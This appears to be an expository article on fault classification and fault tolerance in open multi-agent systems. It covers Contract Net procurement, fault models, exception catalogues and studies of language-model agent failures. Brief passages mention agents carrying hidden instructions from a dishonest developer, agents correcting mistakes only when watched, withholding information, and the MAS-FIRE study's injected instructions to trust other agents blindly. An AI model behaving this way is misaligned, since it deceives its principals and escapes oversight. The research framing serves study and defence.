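# How Open Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail, and the Fault-Tolerance Mechanisms That Address Each Kind of Failure

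## Open systems, faults and failures: the basic terms

A software agent is a program that works on a task for a person or organisation, called its principal, and chooses its own steps. A multi-agent system contains more than one agent, and each can affect what the others do or know. *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) describes open systems as those in which agents belong to a variety of stakeholders and can enter and leave at any time. An online market where companies' purchasing agents deal with sellers' agents is open in this sense, while a team of agents that one company runs on its own servers is closed.

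Klein and Dellarocas (2000) observed in *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* that the vast majority of earlier work assumed closed systems, with well-behaved agents on reliable machines, all under central control. They expected open systems to have problems with broken hosts and links, agents that break the rules, and harmful interactions among agents that work as intended.

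The operator of a closed system has four advantages that disappear once outsiders can join. First, the operator built or chose every agent and so knows how each one works, whereas agents in an open system cannot see how the others work. Second, the operator knows which agent is which and who answers for it. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Third, the operator can read every log, while a participant in an open system sees little beyond its own messages. Fourth, the operator can switch off any agent, which nobody can do to a stranger's agent running on a stranger's server.

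Openness is a matter of degree. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, grades deployments into three tiers by how much common governance binds the agents. A marketplace with a strict operator, for example, can restore some of what openness takes away by checking members' identities when they join and expelling those who cheat.

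Most agents now entering such settings run on large language models. Each model sits inside software that repeats a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool (such as a web browser, a database or a payment service), and the model reads the outcome. Shared protocols and directories connect these agents to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol gives agents a common way to call outside tools, and public directories list servers that offer them. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship on these servers rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, so agents increasingly choose from tools that other agents have supplied. In the AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents published machine-readable contact files and registered themselves in public directories so that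 outside agents could find them. Agents can also spend money. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, launched in Australia in January 2026.

Businesses were still cautious about agents in mid-2026. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly kept their customer-facing agents on narrow tasks, and few had deliberately connected agents to one another. A fully open procurement market therefore goes beyond common practice, though its parts exist.

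### A procurement market run by the Contract Net

Such a market needs a procedure for matching work to workers. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) proposed one that later researchers adopted widely. Smith designed it for networks of cooperating processors, used distributed sensing as the test problem, and modelled it on contract negotiation. A "manager" has a task and a "contractor" carries it out. In a procurement market, the manager is the buyer and the contractor is the supplier.

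Suppose a hospital needs 2,000 sterile surgical gowns by 4 March. If nothing goes wrong, one round runs as follows.

1. Suppliers' agents tell a matchmaker what they can do. The matchmaker is a directory that indexes agents by the skills they claim.
2. The hospital's agent asks the matchmaker for gown makers and sends them an announcement. It has four parts: a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet (here, a licence for medical textiles), the information a bid must contain (price and delivery date), and a deadline for bids.
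3. Each supplier checks that it is eligible and ranks the announcement against others it has received. Suppliers with free capacity then decide whether to bid. A bid is binding.
4. The hospital's agent ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as it sees a satisfactory one, or wait for the deadline. The award message carries the details that the winner needs to start work.
5. The winner can sew gowns but has no steriliser. It announces sterilisation as a task of its own, collects bids, and hires a subcontractor. In this smaller round the supplier is the buyer.
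6. The subcontractor reports to the supplier when the gowns are sterile, and the supplier delivers them and sends a final report to the hospital. The hospital pays.

Smith's processors were not paid, so a market has to add payment. The rest follows the protocol, which also lets a contractor send interim reports and a manager terminate a contract. Terminating a contract also ends any outstanding subcontracts.

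The design has no central controller or data store. Any agent can be a buyer in one contract and a supplier in another, and a newcomer can start bidding without first notifying the others. Smith pointed out that no single node's failure can completely block negotiation, and that a manager that detects a contractor's failure can announce the task again.

These strengths depend on assumptions that suit a closed system better. Smith assumed that an underlying network delivers messages reliably and that all nodes share a common language. Bidders describe their own abilities, and the protocol has no step for checking whether those descriptions are true. Smith's managers could broadcast to every node, which is impractical in a large market. Using a matchmaker instead adds another weak point, because a market that relies on one directory has trouble when the directory goes down. *Towards a fault-tolerant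 multi-agent system architecture* (Kumar and Cohen, 2000) treats the loss of such go-betweens, which it calls brokers, as a central design problem.

### From fault to error to failure

People use "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, and so did engineers until a long effort to standardise the terms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the fullest statement of that standard. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

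In the example, the sterilisation firm's agent has a bug that makes it read the month before the day. The fault is dormant while the dates are unambiguous, such as 25/03, which can only mean 25 March. Then the gown order arrives, due back on 02/03. The agent reads this as 3 February, which has already passed, and its scheduling routine moves the job to the next free slot, two weeks late. The fault is now active and the schedule contains an error. Many errors never become failures, and nobody outside the firm will notice this one if a clerk corrects the entry in time. The failure occurs when 2 March passes and the gowns are not ready.

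The missed date is an external fault for the gown supplier. It puts an error into the supplier's delivery plan, and unless the supplier has spare time or another steriliser, it delivers late to the hospital, which is a failure of its own. One agent's failure is therefore a fault for the next agent, and in an open system each agent in the chain may belong to a different company. The hospital sees that the gowns are late but not the date format that caused the delay.

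Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is meant to do rather than its written specification, because the specification can itself be wrong. They accept that this leaves some failures open to dispute. Disputes are more likely in an open market, where the parties have different principals and nobody has the authority to decide what the whole system is for.

The same terms cover dishonesty. A supplier that lies about its stock introduces a malicious fault, and the lie can spread down the chain just as the date bug did. The terms are harder to apply to an emergent failure, in which every agent does its job and the outcome is still bad. One can attribute the fault to the market's rules, which did not describe what the participants needed, but the rules may have no single author who could repair them.

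They also define trust as accepted dependence. A buyer trusts a supplier to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the supplier's failures, whether or not anyone decided to trust it.

### The ladder of fault models

A fault model is an assumption about how badly a faulty agent can behave, and a designer has to make one before choosing a defence. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) orders the standard models from the most restricted behaviour to the least.

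| Fault model | What the faulty agent does | In the gown market |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops and does nothing more | The winning supplier's server dies after the award |
| Omission | Fails to send or receive some messages | A supplier's bid never reaches the hospital |
| Timing | Acts too early or too late | A bid arrives after the deadline |
| Incorrect computation | Produces a wrong result, the same for everyone | A supplier misplaces a decimal point and quotes every buyer the same wrong price |
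| Byzantine | Anything at all, including lies that differ from one listener to the next | A supplier promises the same 2,000 gowns to three hospitals |

Each model contains the ones above it. Kuper (2020) explained in a lecture that a crash is an omission fault in which every message is lost, and an omission is a timing fault in which the reply is infinitely late. A defence that handles Byzantine faults therefore handles all the others. It also needs more resources, because working agents can reach agreement more easily when they can assume more about the faulty ones. Barborak and colleagues add milder versions of the two extremes, crash and Byzantine faults. A fail-stop agent crashes but alerts the others. An authenticated Byzantine agent can do anything except alter a signed message without detection.

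A Byzantine fault need not be deliberate, although the name comes from a story about treacherous generals. Language-model agents can fabricate answers, and small changes in the wording of a request can change their replies. If two hospitals word the same question about stock slightly differently and a supplier's agent gives them different answers, the supplier has committed a Byzantine fault without intending to deceive anyone.

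In a closed system, an engineer can build components that fail only in mild ways, such as going silent instead of sending nonsense. A buyer in an open market cannot impose that on a supplier. The buyer can save money by assuming that suppliers fail only by crashing, but that assumption may be false.

### Tolerating faults: safety and liveness

A system can act on a fault at several points. Prevention keeps the fault out, as when the hospital deals only with licensed suppliers. Masking lets the fault happen but hides its effect. For example, if the hospital orders from two suppliers, one late delivery makes no difference. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, perhaps because a progress report has not come. Recovery brings the system back to correct service, for example by announcing the task again. Avižienis and colleagues note that masking can conceal the gradual loss of the spares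 it depends on, so practical systems usually combine it with detection.

Openness changes how much each of these can contribute. The hospital cannot review the sterilisation firm's code or fix the date bug, so it can prevent such faults only by choosing its partner carefully. Much of its protection has to come from tolerating faults that other people's agents have already committed.

Fault tolerance should preserve two kinds of property. Safety means that nothing wrong happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) illustrates them with a crossroads. A safety property is that two traffic lights never show green at once, and a liveness property is that every waiting car eventually gets to cross. In the gown market, "the hospital never pays twice for one order" is safety, and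 "every order eventually ends in a delivery or a refusal" is liveness.

Formally, a run of the system is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of runs. In a safety property, every run outside the set has a definite moment of violation, after which no continuation can bring it back into the set. In a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued into a run that belongs to the set. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification needs both, because an agent that does nothing satisfies a safety property such as never paying twice.

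If a supplier promises to deliver gowns "eventually", the hospital can never prove a breach by waiting, because the gowns may still come. A deadline of 4 March turns the promise into a safety property. If the gowns have not arrived by the end of that day, the supplier has broken the promise and the hospital can act.

Gärtner classified fault-tolerant systems by whether they preserve safety, liveness or both when faults occur. If a system preserves both, its tolerance is masking, and users notice nothing. If it preserves only safety, it is fail-safe, like a market that freezes payment whenever the buyer's and supplier's records disagree. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket combined the two, masking the failure of a single component and stopping in a safe state after two successive failures. If a system preserves only liveness, its tolerance is nonmasking. For example, the hospital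 might briefly hold two contracts for the same gowns until its agent detects the duplicate and cancels one. Detection alone can be enough for safety, since an agent that detects a fault can stop. Liveness also requires correction, which is harder than detection.

All of these forms require redundancy, by which Gärtner means states or actions that the system never uses when nothing goes wrong. A backup steriliser and the routine that announces a failed task again are both redundant in this sense. The operator of a closed system can add spares at will. In an open market, many of the spares are other companies' agents, and a backup steriliser's agent may misread the same date if it runs the same scheduling software as the agent it replaces.

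## Classification by cause: infrastructure, agents and interaction

A fault model describes how a component misbehaves, but not why. If a gown supplier stops answering, the hospital cannot tell whether the supplier's server crashed, a message was lost, or the supplier chose not to reply, and the sensible response depends on the cause. Several researchers have therefore classified the faults of multi-agent systems by cause.

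### Three classes of cause

Klein and Dellarocas named the three kinds of problem they expected in open systems: unreliable infrastructure, non-compliant agents and emergent dysfunction. The Contract Net turned out to be prone to all three. They called any departure from ideal behaviour an "exception", which covers faults, errors and failures.

Unreliable infrastructure means trouble in the hosts that agents run on or the links between them. One result is agent death. If the gown supplier's server fails for good after the award, the hospital gets no gowns. The sterilisation firm keeps a slot free for gowns that will never arrive, so its task is an "orphan". The matchmaker still lists the dead supplier, so other buyers waste messages on it. Larger systems have more of these problems because they have more hosts and links that can fail.

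Non-compliant agents break the system's rules through bugs, incompetence or malice. Klein and Dellarocas imagine an agent that tells the matchmaker it has every skill, bids on every announced task with a promise to finish almost instantly, and then returns wrong results or none at all. If buyers choose the fastest bid, one such agent could win most of the market's work.

Emergent dysfunction comes from interactions among agents that may all be following the rules. An example in the Contract Net protocol is resource poaching, in which long, low-priority jobs occupy the suppliers before an urgent one arrives. The problem is an unexpected consequence of the protocol itself rather than a mistake by any agent.

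### Finding exceptions by listing commitments

Klein and Dellarocas devised role commitment violation analysis to give designers a list of things to guard against, which the three broad classes do not provide. It starts from the idea that agents coordinate by making commitments to each other, so an exception is a way of breaking a commitment. The analysis has three steps.

1. List every role in the system, including those that descriptions of a protocol usually leave out, such as the message network and the host computers.
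2. For each role, list what it needs from the others in order to do its own job. This covers everything the role ideally needs, whether or not anyone has promised it.
3. For each of these commitments, list the ways in which the other party could break it.

Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how a system's components can fail. A hospital cannot analyze a stranger's agent this way because it cannot inspect the agent's internal workings, but it can list what it needs from the agent and ask how each need might go unmet. Klein and Dellarocas therefore thought their method suited open systems particularly well.

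Message delivery is the simplest case. Every agent needs the network to bring the right message to the right place at the right time, and the network can fail on each count:

- **Wrong thing.** The message arrives garbled, and an order for 2,000 gowns becomes an order for 200.
- **Wrong place.** The network drops the award message or delivers it to another supplier.
- **Wrong time.** A bid arrives after the deadline. A message can also come too early. If a cancellation overtakes the award that it cancels, the supplier's agent may discard it as meaningless and then start work when the award arrives.

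This list applies beyond the gown example and the Contract Net. In *Towards robust multi-agent systems* (2004), Parsons and Klein applied it to double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices. They simulated ten buyers and ten sellers trading a single good through an auctioneer, with some traders never receiving the opening call for bids. They measured the traders' profit as a share of the profit that was possible. Losing some of the calls reduced this share significantly for every bidding strategy but one. That strategy made offers at random and performed so badly that removing a trader was as likely to prevent a loss as a profit. Parsons and Klein then added monitoring software that detected missing calls and had them resent. The markets recovered to a level not significantly different from the error-free one, except under one strategy, for which the data were inconclusive.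 These experiments were preliminary and covered only message faults, but they support the claim that a remedy developed for one protocol can work for another.

Klein and Dellarocas found 17 commitments between agents in the Contract Net. One requires a supplier to tell the matchmaker about changes in its skills, accurately and promptly. Suppose the sterilisation firm's only steam chamber breaks down. Its agent might say nothing, report the loss a week late, or withdraw the wrong skill from the directory. In each case the matchmaker goes on sending buyers to a firm that cannot do the work. A dead agent also breaks this commitment, because it cannot report that its skills are no longer available. A server crash, which is an infrastructure fault, therefore immediately causes a breach between agents.

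Another of the 17 commitments requires a buyer to send only legitimate announcements. The gown supplier breaks it by advertising for a steriliser after the hospital has cancelled the order. The supplier may not have heard about the cancellation yet, so a broken commitment does not prove bad faith.

Emergent dysfunctions correspond to a third group of commitments, which the system's manager makes to keep the whole system working well. Klein and Dellarocas give the example of maintaining the right mix of skills among suppliers. These commitments fit open systems awkwardly, because an open system may have no manager to hold responsible. If a market has fifty sewing firms and one steriliser, orders will pile up even if every firm keeps its commitments. A marketplace's operator can act as manager, but without an operator, nobody has committed to meeting the need that the analysis identifies.

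Klein and Dellarocas believed they had found all, or nearly all, the exception types for their version of the Contract Net. They checked their list against the published work on the protocol and found that it included every exception described there, along with many others. This check would miss any exception that everyone had overlooked. Klein and Dellarocas acknowledged that the method needed careful human judgement, and they were still looking for a way to guarantee a complete list.

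### A catalogue of exceptions and handlers

By 2000 they had catalogued over 300 exception types across several families of protocols, together with ways of dealing with them, which they called handlers. They drew the handlers from more than 60 publications in fields as different as robotics and management science. Unlike exception types, handlers do not form a closed set, since people can always invent another. Klein and Dellarocas sorted them into four kinds. Two apply before an exception occurs and two afterwards, as the handlers for agent death illustrate:

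- **Anticipate:** attach a supplier's record of past breakdowns to each bid it makes.
- **Avoid:** remove bids from unreliable suppliers before the buyer sees them.
- **Detect:** ask the supplier at intervals whether it is still running.
- **Resolve:** have the buyer announce the task again.

In this design, a sentinel (a monitor between an agent and the rest of the system) carries out these steps so that the agents can stay simple.

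The catalogue consists of three linked trees, one each for protocols, exceptions and handlers. Entries in each tree inherit from the more general entries above them. Any protocol that allocates resources by choosing among requests, for example, inherits resource poaching as a possible exception. A handler that works for a general type of exception is also a candidate for its subtypes. The designer of a new protocol can therefore start with a list of likely problems and remedies.

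The figure of 300 is a poor measure of how well the catalogue covers what goes wrong in practice. Klein and Dellarocas wrote that they had so far concentrated on infrastructure exceptions in the Contract Net and a handful of other protocols, and that they did not yet know which types mattered most. The total also depends on how finely one divides the types. The entries mix causes and symptoms, because "exception" can mean either. For example, they treat both agent death, which is a fault, and a late task, which is a failure that agent death might explain, as exceptions.

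Cataloguing exceptions in advance did not become routine either. *Exception Handling in Multiagent Organizations*, a later paper, observed that models of agent organisations still lacked a systematic way to address exceptions and designers usually resorted to ad hoc solutions.

### What autonomy adds

Avižienis and colleagues had meanwhile published a much finer classification of faults in computer systems in general. It describes each fault by whether it arose during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, whether nature or a person caused it, whether any person who caused it acted maliciously, and whether it is temporary or permanent. Each plausible combination of these properties is a class of fault. For instance, a cut network cable and a programmer's mistake fall into different classes.

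Potiron, Taillibert and El Fallah Seghrouchni (2009), in *A New Performative for Handling Lack of Answers of Autonomous Agents*, argued that these classes omit faults that arise when components can make their own choices. An autonomous agent may decide not to do what another agent expects. They called the resulting faults behavioural faults and traced them to "the power to say no". They added 12 classes to the 25 in their version of the taxonomy. Six concern an agent's difficulty in adapting to others it cannot predict, and six concern the freedom of those others to act unpredictably.

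The "empty mailbox problem" illustrates the idea. An agent waits for a message that never comes, and any of the 37 classes can be the cause. The network may have lost the message, the other agent may have crashed or contain a bug, the protocol may be flawed, or the other agent may have chosen not to reply.

An agent's refusal to answer a request can be a fault for one party and correct behaviour for the other. Suppose the hospital asks its supplier to deliver two days early. The supplier's agent has no spare capacity and a policy of ignoring requests it cannot meet, so it does not reply, as its principal intended. The hospital's agent keeps waiting for an answer, and its delivery plan rests on a date that nobody has agreed to. The supplier's silence caused this error in the plan, so it can count as a fault in the hospital's system.

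An agent that declines to do what another wants can be at fault if it had committed to do it. In the Contract Net, a supplier that sees an announcement may choose not to bid. This may upset the buyer's plans, but the buyer has no grounds for complaint. A bid is binding, however, so a supplier that stays silent after winning the contract can be in breach.

Role commitment violation analysis can accommodate both, because its second step lists what each role ideally needs as well as what others have promised. Klein and Dellarocas included these idealised commitments to find places where one role relies on an assumption that another is not bound to satisfy. "Violation" is a harsh word for such a case, however, and the distinction matters in practice, because a market that recorded every refusal as misconduct would give suppliers a reason to accept work they could not do.

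Potiron, El Fallah Seghrouchni and Taillibert (2013) extended this work in a short book, *From Fault Classification to Fault Tolerance for Multi-Agent Systems*. They wanted designers to use the classification from the start of a project to specify which faults they expected. There are so many fault-tolerance methods that only an expert can easily choose among them. They argue that describing each method by the classes of fault it handles would give designers a common basis for comparison.

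### Malice and bugs from the outside

The class of non-compliant agents includes both those that deceive deliberately and those that fail by mistake. Avižienis and colleagues separate the two because they classify faults partly by whether they are malicious, but an outsider often lacks the information to do so. The hospital sees only messages and deliveries. A supplier that promises gowns in three days and takes ten might be lying to win the contract, have a bug in its calendar, or run on a language model that generated a false delivery date.

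A record of past behaviour helps only in some cases. Suppose a buyer starts out believing that bugs are nine times as common as fraud. It then sees a supplier promise delivery earlier than it manages in eight orders out of eight. A fraudster would do this every time. A bug that shifted dates at random would favour the supplier about half the time, so it would produce eight such errors in a row with a probability of 1 in 256. Bayes' rule multiplies the buyer's starting odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

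(1 / 9) × (1 / (1/256)) = 256 / 9 ≈ 28

Fraud is now about 28 times as likely as a random bug. But a bug can be systematic. An agent that mistakes working days for calendar days will promise dates that are too early every time, as the fraudster does. The two probabilities are then equal, so the odds remain nine to one in favour of a bug however many orders the buyer examines. To learn more, the buyer needs a situation in which a liar and a faulty agent would act differently. The buyer could point out the mistake and see whether the supplier corrects it, but a liar who knows that someone is watching may correct it too.

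It can also be unclear whose intent matters. An honest firm may run an agent that contains hidden instructions from a dishonest developer. An agent may also harm others without breaking any rule. In their work on auctions, Parsons and Klein reserved "fraud" for collusion between traders. They did not apply it to a buyer who offers less than it thinks the goods are worth, because that is ordinary bargaining.

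One way around the problem is to judge what an agent does and leave its motive aside. *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* evaluates commitments by what happens in the world rather than in any agent's mind, unless the commitment is itself about a mental state. If the supplier committed to deliver the gowns by 4 March and they did not arrive, it broke the commitment, whatever it intended. The fraud handlers that Klein and Dellarocas proposed work in this way, tracking which agents consistently miss the agreed cost, quality or time and then excluding or ignoring them.

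Excluding an agent protects buyers whether the agent is dishonest or broken, but it treats both cases the same way. A firm with a calendar bug might need only a message explaining the mistake, and excluding it deprives the market of a good supplier. A fraudster will look for a way around the exclusion, perhaps by returning under a new name. A penalty may deter someone who is considering cheating, but it cannot prevent an unintended bug and may only prompt the firm to fix it. A market can stop dealing with an agent without knowing its intent, but it needs some view of intent to decide what to do next.

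### Incidents with several causes

The hospital may have several possible explanations for a late order. Klein and Dellarocas listed three: the supplier died, the message carrying the results got lost, or nobody could find a subcontractor with the right skills. They regarded choosing among such explanations as an open problem. Inferring causes from symptoms requires either a full list of how failures lead to one another or a model of how each agent behaves, and a buyer in an open system rarely has such a model.

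Sometimes a failure has more than one cause. The usual safeguard in the Contract Net is a timeout, after which the buyer announces the task again if the results have not arrived by the promised date. *An Experimental Evaluation of Domain-Independent Fault Handling Services in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Dellarocas and Klein, 2000) describes how this can turn one agent's death into a chain of failures, called unzippering. Suppose the steriliser's server crashes. The gown supplier waits until the steriliser's deadline passes and then looks for another steriliser. This makes the supplier late too, so the hospital's own timeout expires and it announces the whole order again, although the supplier is still working on it. If the hospital was buying on behalf of a regional health service, the service may do the same. In the paper's experiments, each top-level task needed up to 15 agents arranged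 in four levels, so a death at the bottom could trigger timeouts at every level above it.

An infrastructure fault started this incident, and the interaction of the timeouts spread it, though no agent broke a rule. An investigator who classified the incident as "infrastructure" would focus on making the servers more reliable, while one who classified it as "emergent" would focus on the timeout rule. Both changes would help, so the classes are more useful for labeling each contributing cause than for classifying whole incidents.

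The date bug would also need two labels if all the market's sterilisers shared it. Each job would be late because of the bug, which is a case of non-compliance, and no alternative would be available because the whole market relied on one piece of software.

### When "emergent" explains something

Failures caused by unreliable infrastructure or non-compliance can, at least in principle, be traced to a faulty component or agent. Emergent dysfunction has no such source, so the label is easy to misuse. Investigators who find no broken link and no agent that broke a rule may call an incident emergent when they simply do not know the cause, and better records might later reveal an ordinary bug.

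To justify the label, an investigator has to explain which rules or habits of the agents combined, under what conditions, and how they produced the harm. The outcome should also be reproducible in a simulation where every agent follows the rules and every message arrives. Resource poaching passes this test. Suppliers commit themselves to long jobs before more urgent ones appear, so the jobs waiting have a measurably higher average priority than the jobs in progress.

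Some other entries in the Klein and Dellarocas catalogue describe a mechanism, such as "circular wait deadlock", in which each agent waits for another in a ring and none can proceed. Others, such as "missed opportunities" and "solution worsens problem", describe only a result, and an investigator would still have to find out how it came about. The stock market crash of 1987 is an intermediate case. Klein and Dellarocas cite the argument that computer programs contributed to it by trading at unprecedented speed and volume. This suggests where to look for the cause, but a full account would have to show how the programs' orders affected one another.

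### Different causes, different remedies

Despite these difficulties, the three classes are useful to a designer because a remedy for one often does nothing for another. Dellarocas and Klein use timeout and retry as an example. It handles agent death, though inefficiently, but it does not stop a buyer from repeatedly choosing the same fraudulent supplier, since a buyer that picks whichever supplier promises to be fastest will pick the same one in the next round. It also does not help with resource poaching, because a new announcement does not free suppliers that are already busy. The hospital's unanswered message shows how different the remedies can be.

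| Why no answer came | Class | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the message | Infrastructure | Send it again |
| The supplier's server died | Infrastructure | Hire another supplier |
| The supplier never meant to fill the order | Non-compliant agent | Hire another supplier and exclude this one from later rounds |
| The supplier was free to refuse and did | Behavioural fault, in the terms of Potiron and colleagues | Ask again, improve the offer or go elsewhere |
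| Every supplier is busy with long, less urgent jobs | Emergent dysfunction | Change which jobs suppliers take first |

Classes and remedies match only loosely. A lost message and a dead server belong to the same class but need different responses, while hiring another supplier helps with three of the five causes. Potiron and colleagues concluded that once a system is running, the most useful thing to know about a fault is whether it is temporary or permanent. Methods suited to permanent faults, such as replacing a partner or making a new plan, take too much effort to use on a fault that will soon pass.

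One proposed low-overhead first response is "resend", in which the waiting agent sends its earlier message again inside a new one, with a note that no answer came. A plain repeat might look like a malfunction, or cause the recipient to carry out the same order twice. The wrapped message avoids both problems and lets the recipient reply that it has already answered. It also gives an agent that chose to stay silent another chance to reply. In tests with lost messages, resend worked if the fault had passed by the time the second message arrived. It would fail if, for example, an overloaded recipient was still overloaded when the second message came.

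The agent resends its message only once, because more messages could add to an overload and an autonomous partner is under no obligation to reply. If there is still no answer, the agent treats the fault as permanent and looks for another partner or another plan. The hospital can follow this sequence without knowing why its supplier went silent. It needs to know the cause only when it decides whether to deal with that supplier again, or when every other supplier is silent too.

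## Classifications drawn from the records of language-model agents

Klein and Dellarocas started from the commitments agents have to each other and asked how each could break. Researchers who study language-model agents have mostly started from observed failures instead. They let teams of agents attempt tasks, record every run, and sort the failures they find. The record of a run, called a trace, contains the agents' messages, their tool calls and the results. Because these agents write to each other in ordinary language, a patient reader can often see where the work went wrong.

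### How researchers build a taxonomy from traces

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy called MAST, which later researchers use as their point of comparison. To build it, six experts first read 150 traces from five open-source systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

The experts used open coding, a social-science method in which readers attach a short label to each passage where something goes wrong, without choosing from a list fixed in advance. In one trace, an agent that operated a phone app had the username format the app required but did not report it to its supervisor, and the login failed repeatedly. The readers then compare labels across traces, merge those that describe the same behaviour and split those that are too broad. They stop when further traces yield nothing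 new.

A list made this way might reflect only its makers' habits of reading, so the next step tests whether different people apply it alike. Three annotators separately labelled five traces, compared their answers, argued over the differences and rewrote the definitions. After three such rounds, covering 15 traces, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

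κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each annotator marks a rare failure as present in 10% of traces. If both did so at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of traces, so raw agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. To reach a kappa of 0.88, they would have to agree on about 98% of traces.

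A kappa of 0.88 shows that the definitions were clear to three people who had just spent hours settling them together, but not that the list is complete. When annotators applied the finished definitions to two systems that had not been used to develop them, kappa was 0.79, which is better evidence that the labels apply to other systems.

People cannot read thousands of such traces, so in the last step a model labels them. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions, some worked examples and one trace at a time. On traces that people had already labelled, the model was right 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Without the worked examples, kappa fell to 0.58 but accuracy was still 89%, because most failures are absent from most traces and "absent" is usually the correct answer. Even with examples, the model missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, so any frequencies it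 produced are approximate.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used models to build most of the taxonomy as well. They studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents with one owner exchange answers over several rounds. Models summarised the debates and proposed labels, and people removed redundant labels. To test the taxonomy, annotators who had not yet seen it described in their own words what had gone wrong in 200 failed debates. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels.

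Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but failures to correct a mistake appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones. A failure mode that is common in failed runs may therefore do little harm, and researchers can only discover this by comparing them with successful runs.

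### MAST: fourteen modes in teams with one owner

Cemri and colleagues applied MAST to 1,642 traces from seven systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or carried out general office and web tasks. The percentages below add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside an assigned role (1.5%) |
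| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the result | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking it partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The failure modes describe behaviour, and the same behaviour can have several causes. If an agent acts without a fact it needs, another agent may have withheld it, the agent itself may have ignored it, or the software may have dropped it from the conversation history. Working out which agent and which step caused a failure has become its own research field, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys it.

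Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from how people organise the agents and would persist with better models. They tested this on ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. In some runs, a junior agent had ended the discussion before the agent playing the chief executive agreed. Letting the chief executive make the final decision raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same underlying model. ChatDev's reviewers had also approved a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. Adding a check of the finished program against the purpose of the task raised the success rate by 15.6%. Completion rates still remained low, so weaknesses in the models may also contribute to the failures.

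Two features of this work limit how well it applies to open markets. The models, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the percentages describe systems that few people would now deploy. Every team also had a single owner and a common goal. MAST could describe the hospital's own team of agents, where one plans purchases and another pays invoices, but it fits the hospital's dealings with a gown supplier less well, because withholding information is a mistake among colleagues but part of the job for a supplier's agent that keeps its lowest acceptable price to itself.

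### MAS-FIRE: injecting faults on purpose

A trace shows what happened, but the reader has to infer why. In fault injection, the cause is known because the experimenter introduces a specific fault and observes how the system responds. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language-model agents.

The classification has 15 fault types, drawn from earlier studies. Eight arise within a single agent: an impossible plan, a plan that omits essential details, lost memory, an over-compressed history, an invented fact, a call to the wrong tool, a tool call with the wrong values, and a tool call in the wrong format. The other seven arise between agents or in their shared instructions. An agent may have two conflicting roles or be instructed to trust another agent blindly. The user's instructions may contradict each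 other or be too vague. Messages may circle back to their sender, arrive many times, or reach agents that have no use for them.

Jia and colleagues injected these faults in three ways, none of which required changes to the agents' code:

- They edited the instructions that an agent or the whole team received, for example by adding an order to accept another agent's statements as true.
- They intercepted an agent's output and altered it before it reached its destination. For faults of meaning, such as a plausible falsehood, another language model did the rewriting.
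- They changed where messages went, or how often they arrived, and left the content alone.

Their main measure is a robustness score, the share of tasks solved without faults that a system still solves with the fault present. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT passes a programming task down a line of specialised agents that share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge agent sends faulty answers back for revision. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website by talking to each other.

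Each system's organisation largely determined which faults it tolerated. When essential details were missing, Camel's score fell to about 67%, while MetaGPT's stayed above 90% because later agents could find the details in the shared pool. When a plan was impossible, MetaGPT passed it on to later agents and its score fell to between 44% and 56%, while Table-Critic's cycle of criticism and revision kept its score above 89%. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated, circular or misdirected, because ordinary code filtered them out before any model had to interpret them. The other two systems had no message layer, so these faults could not be tested in them.

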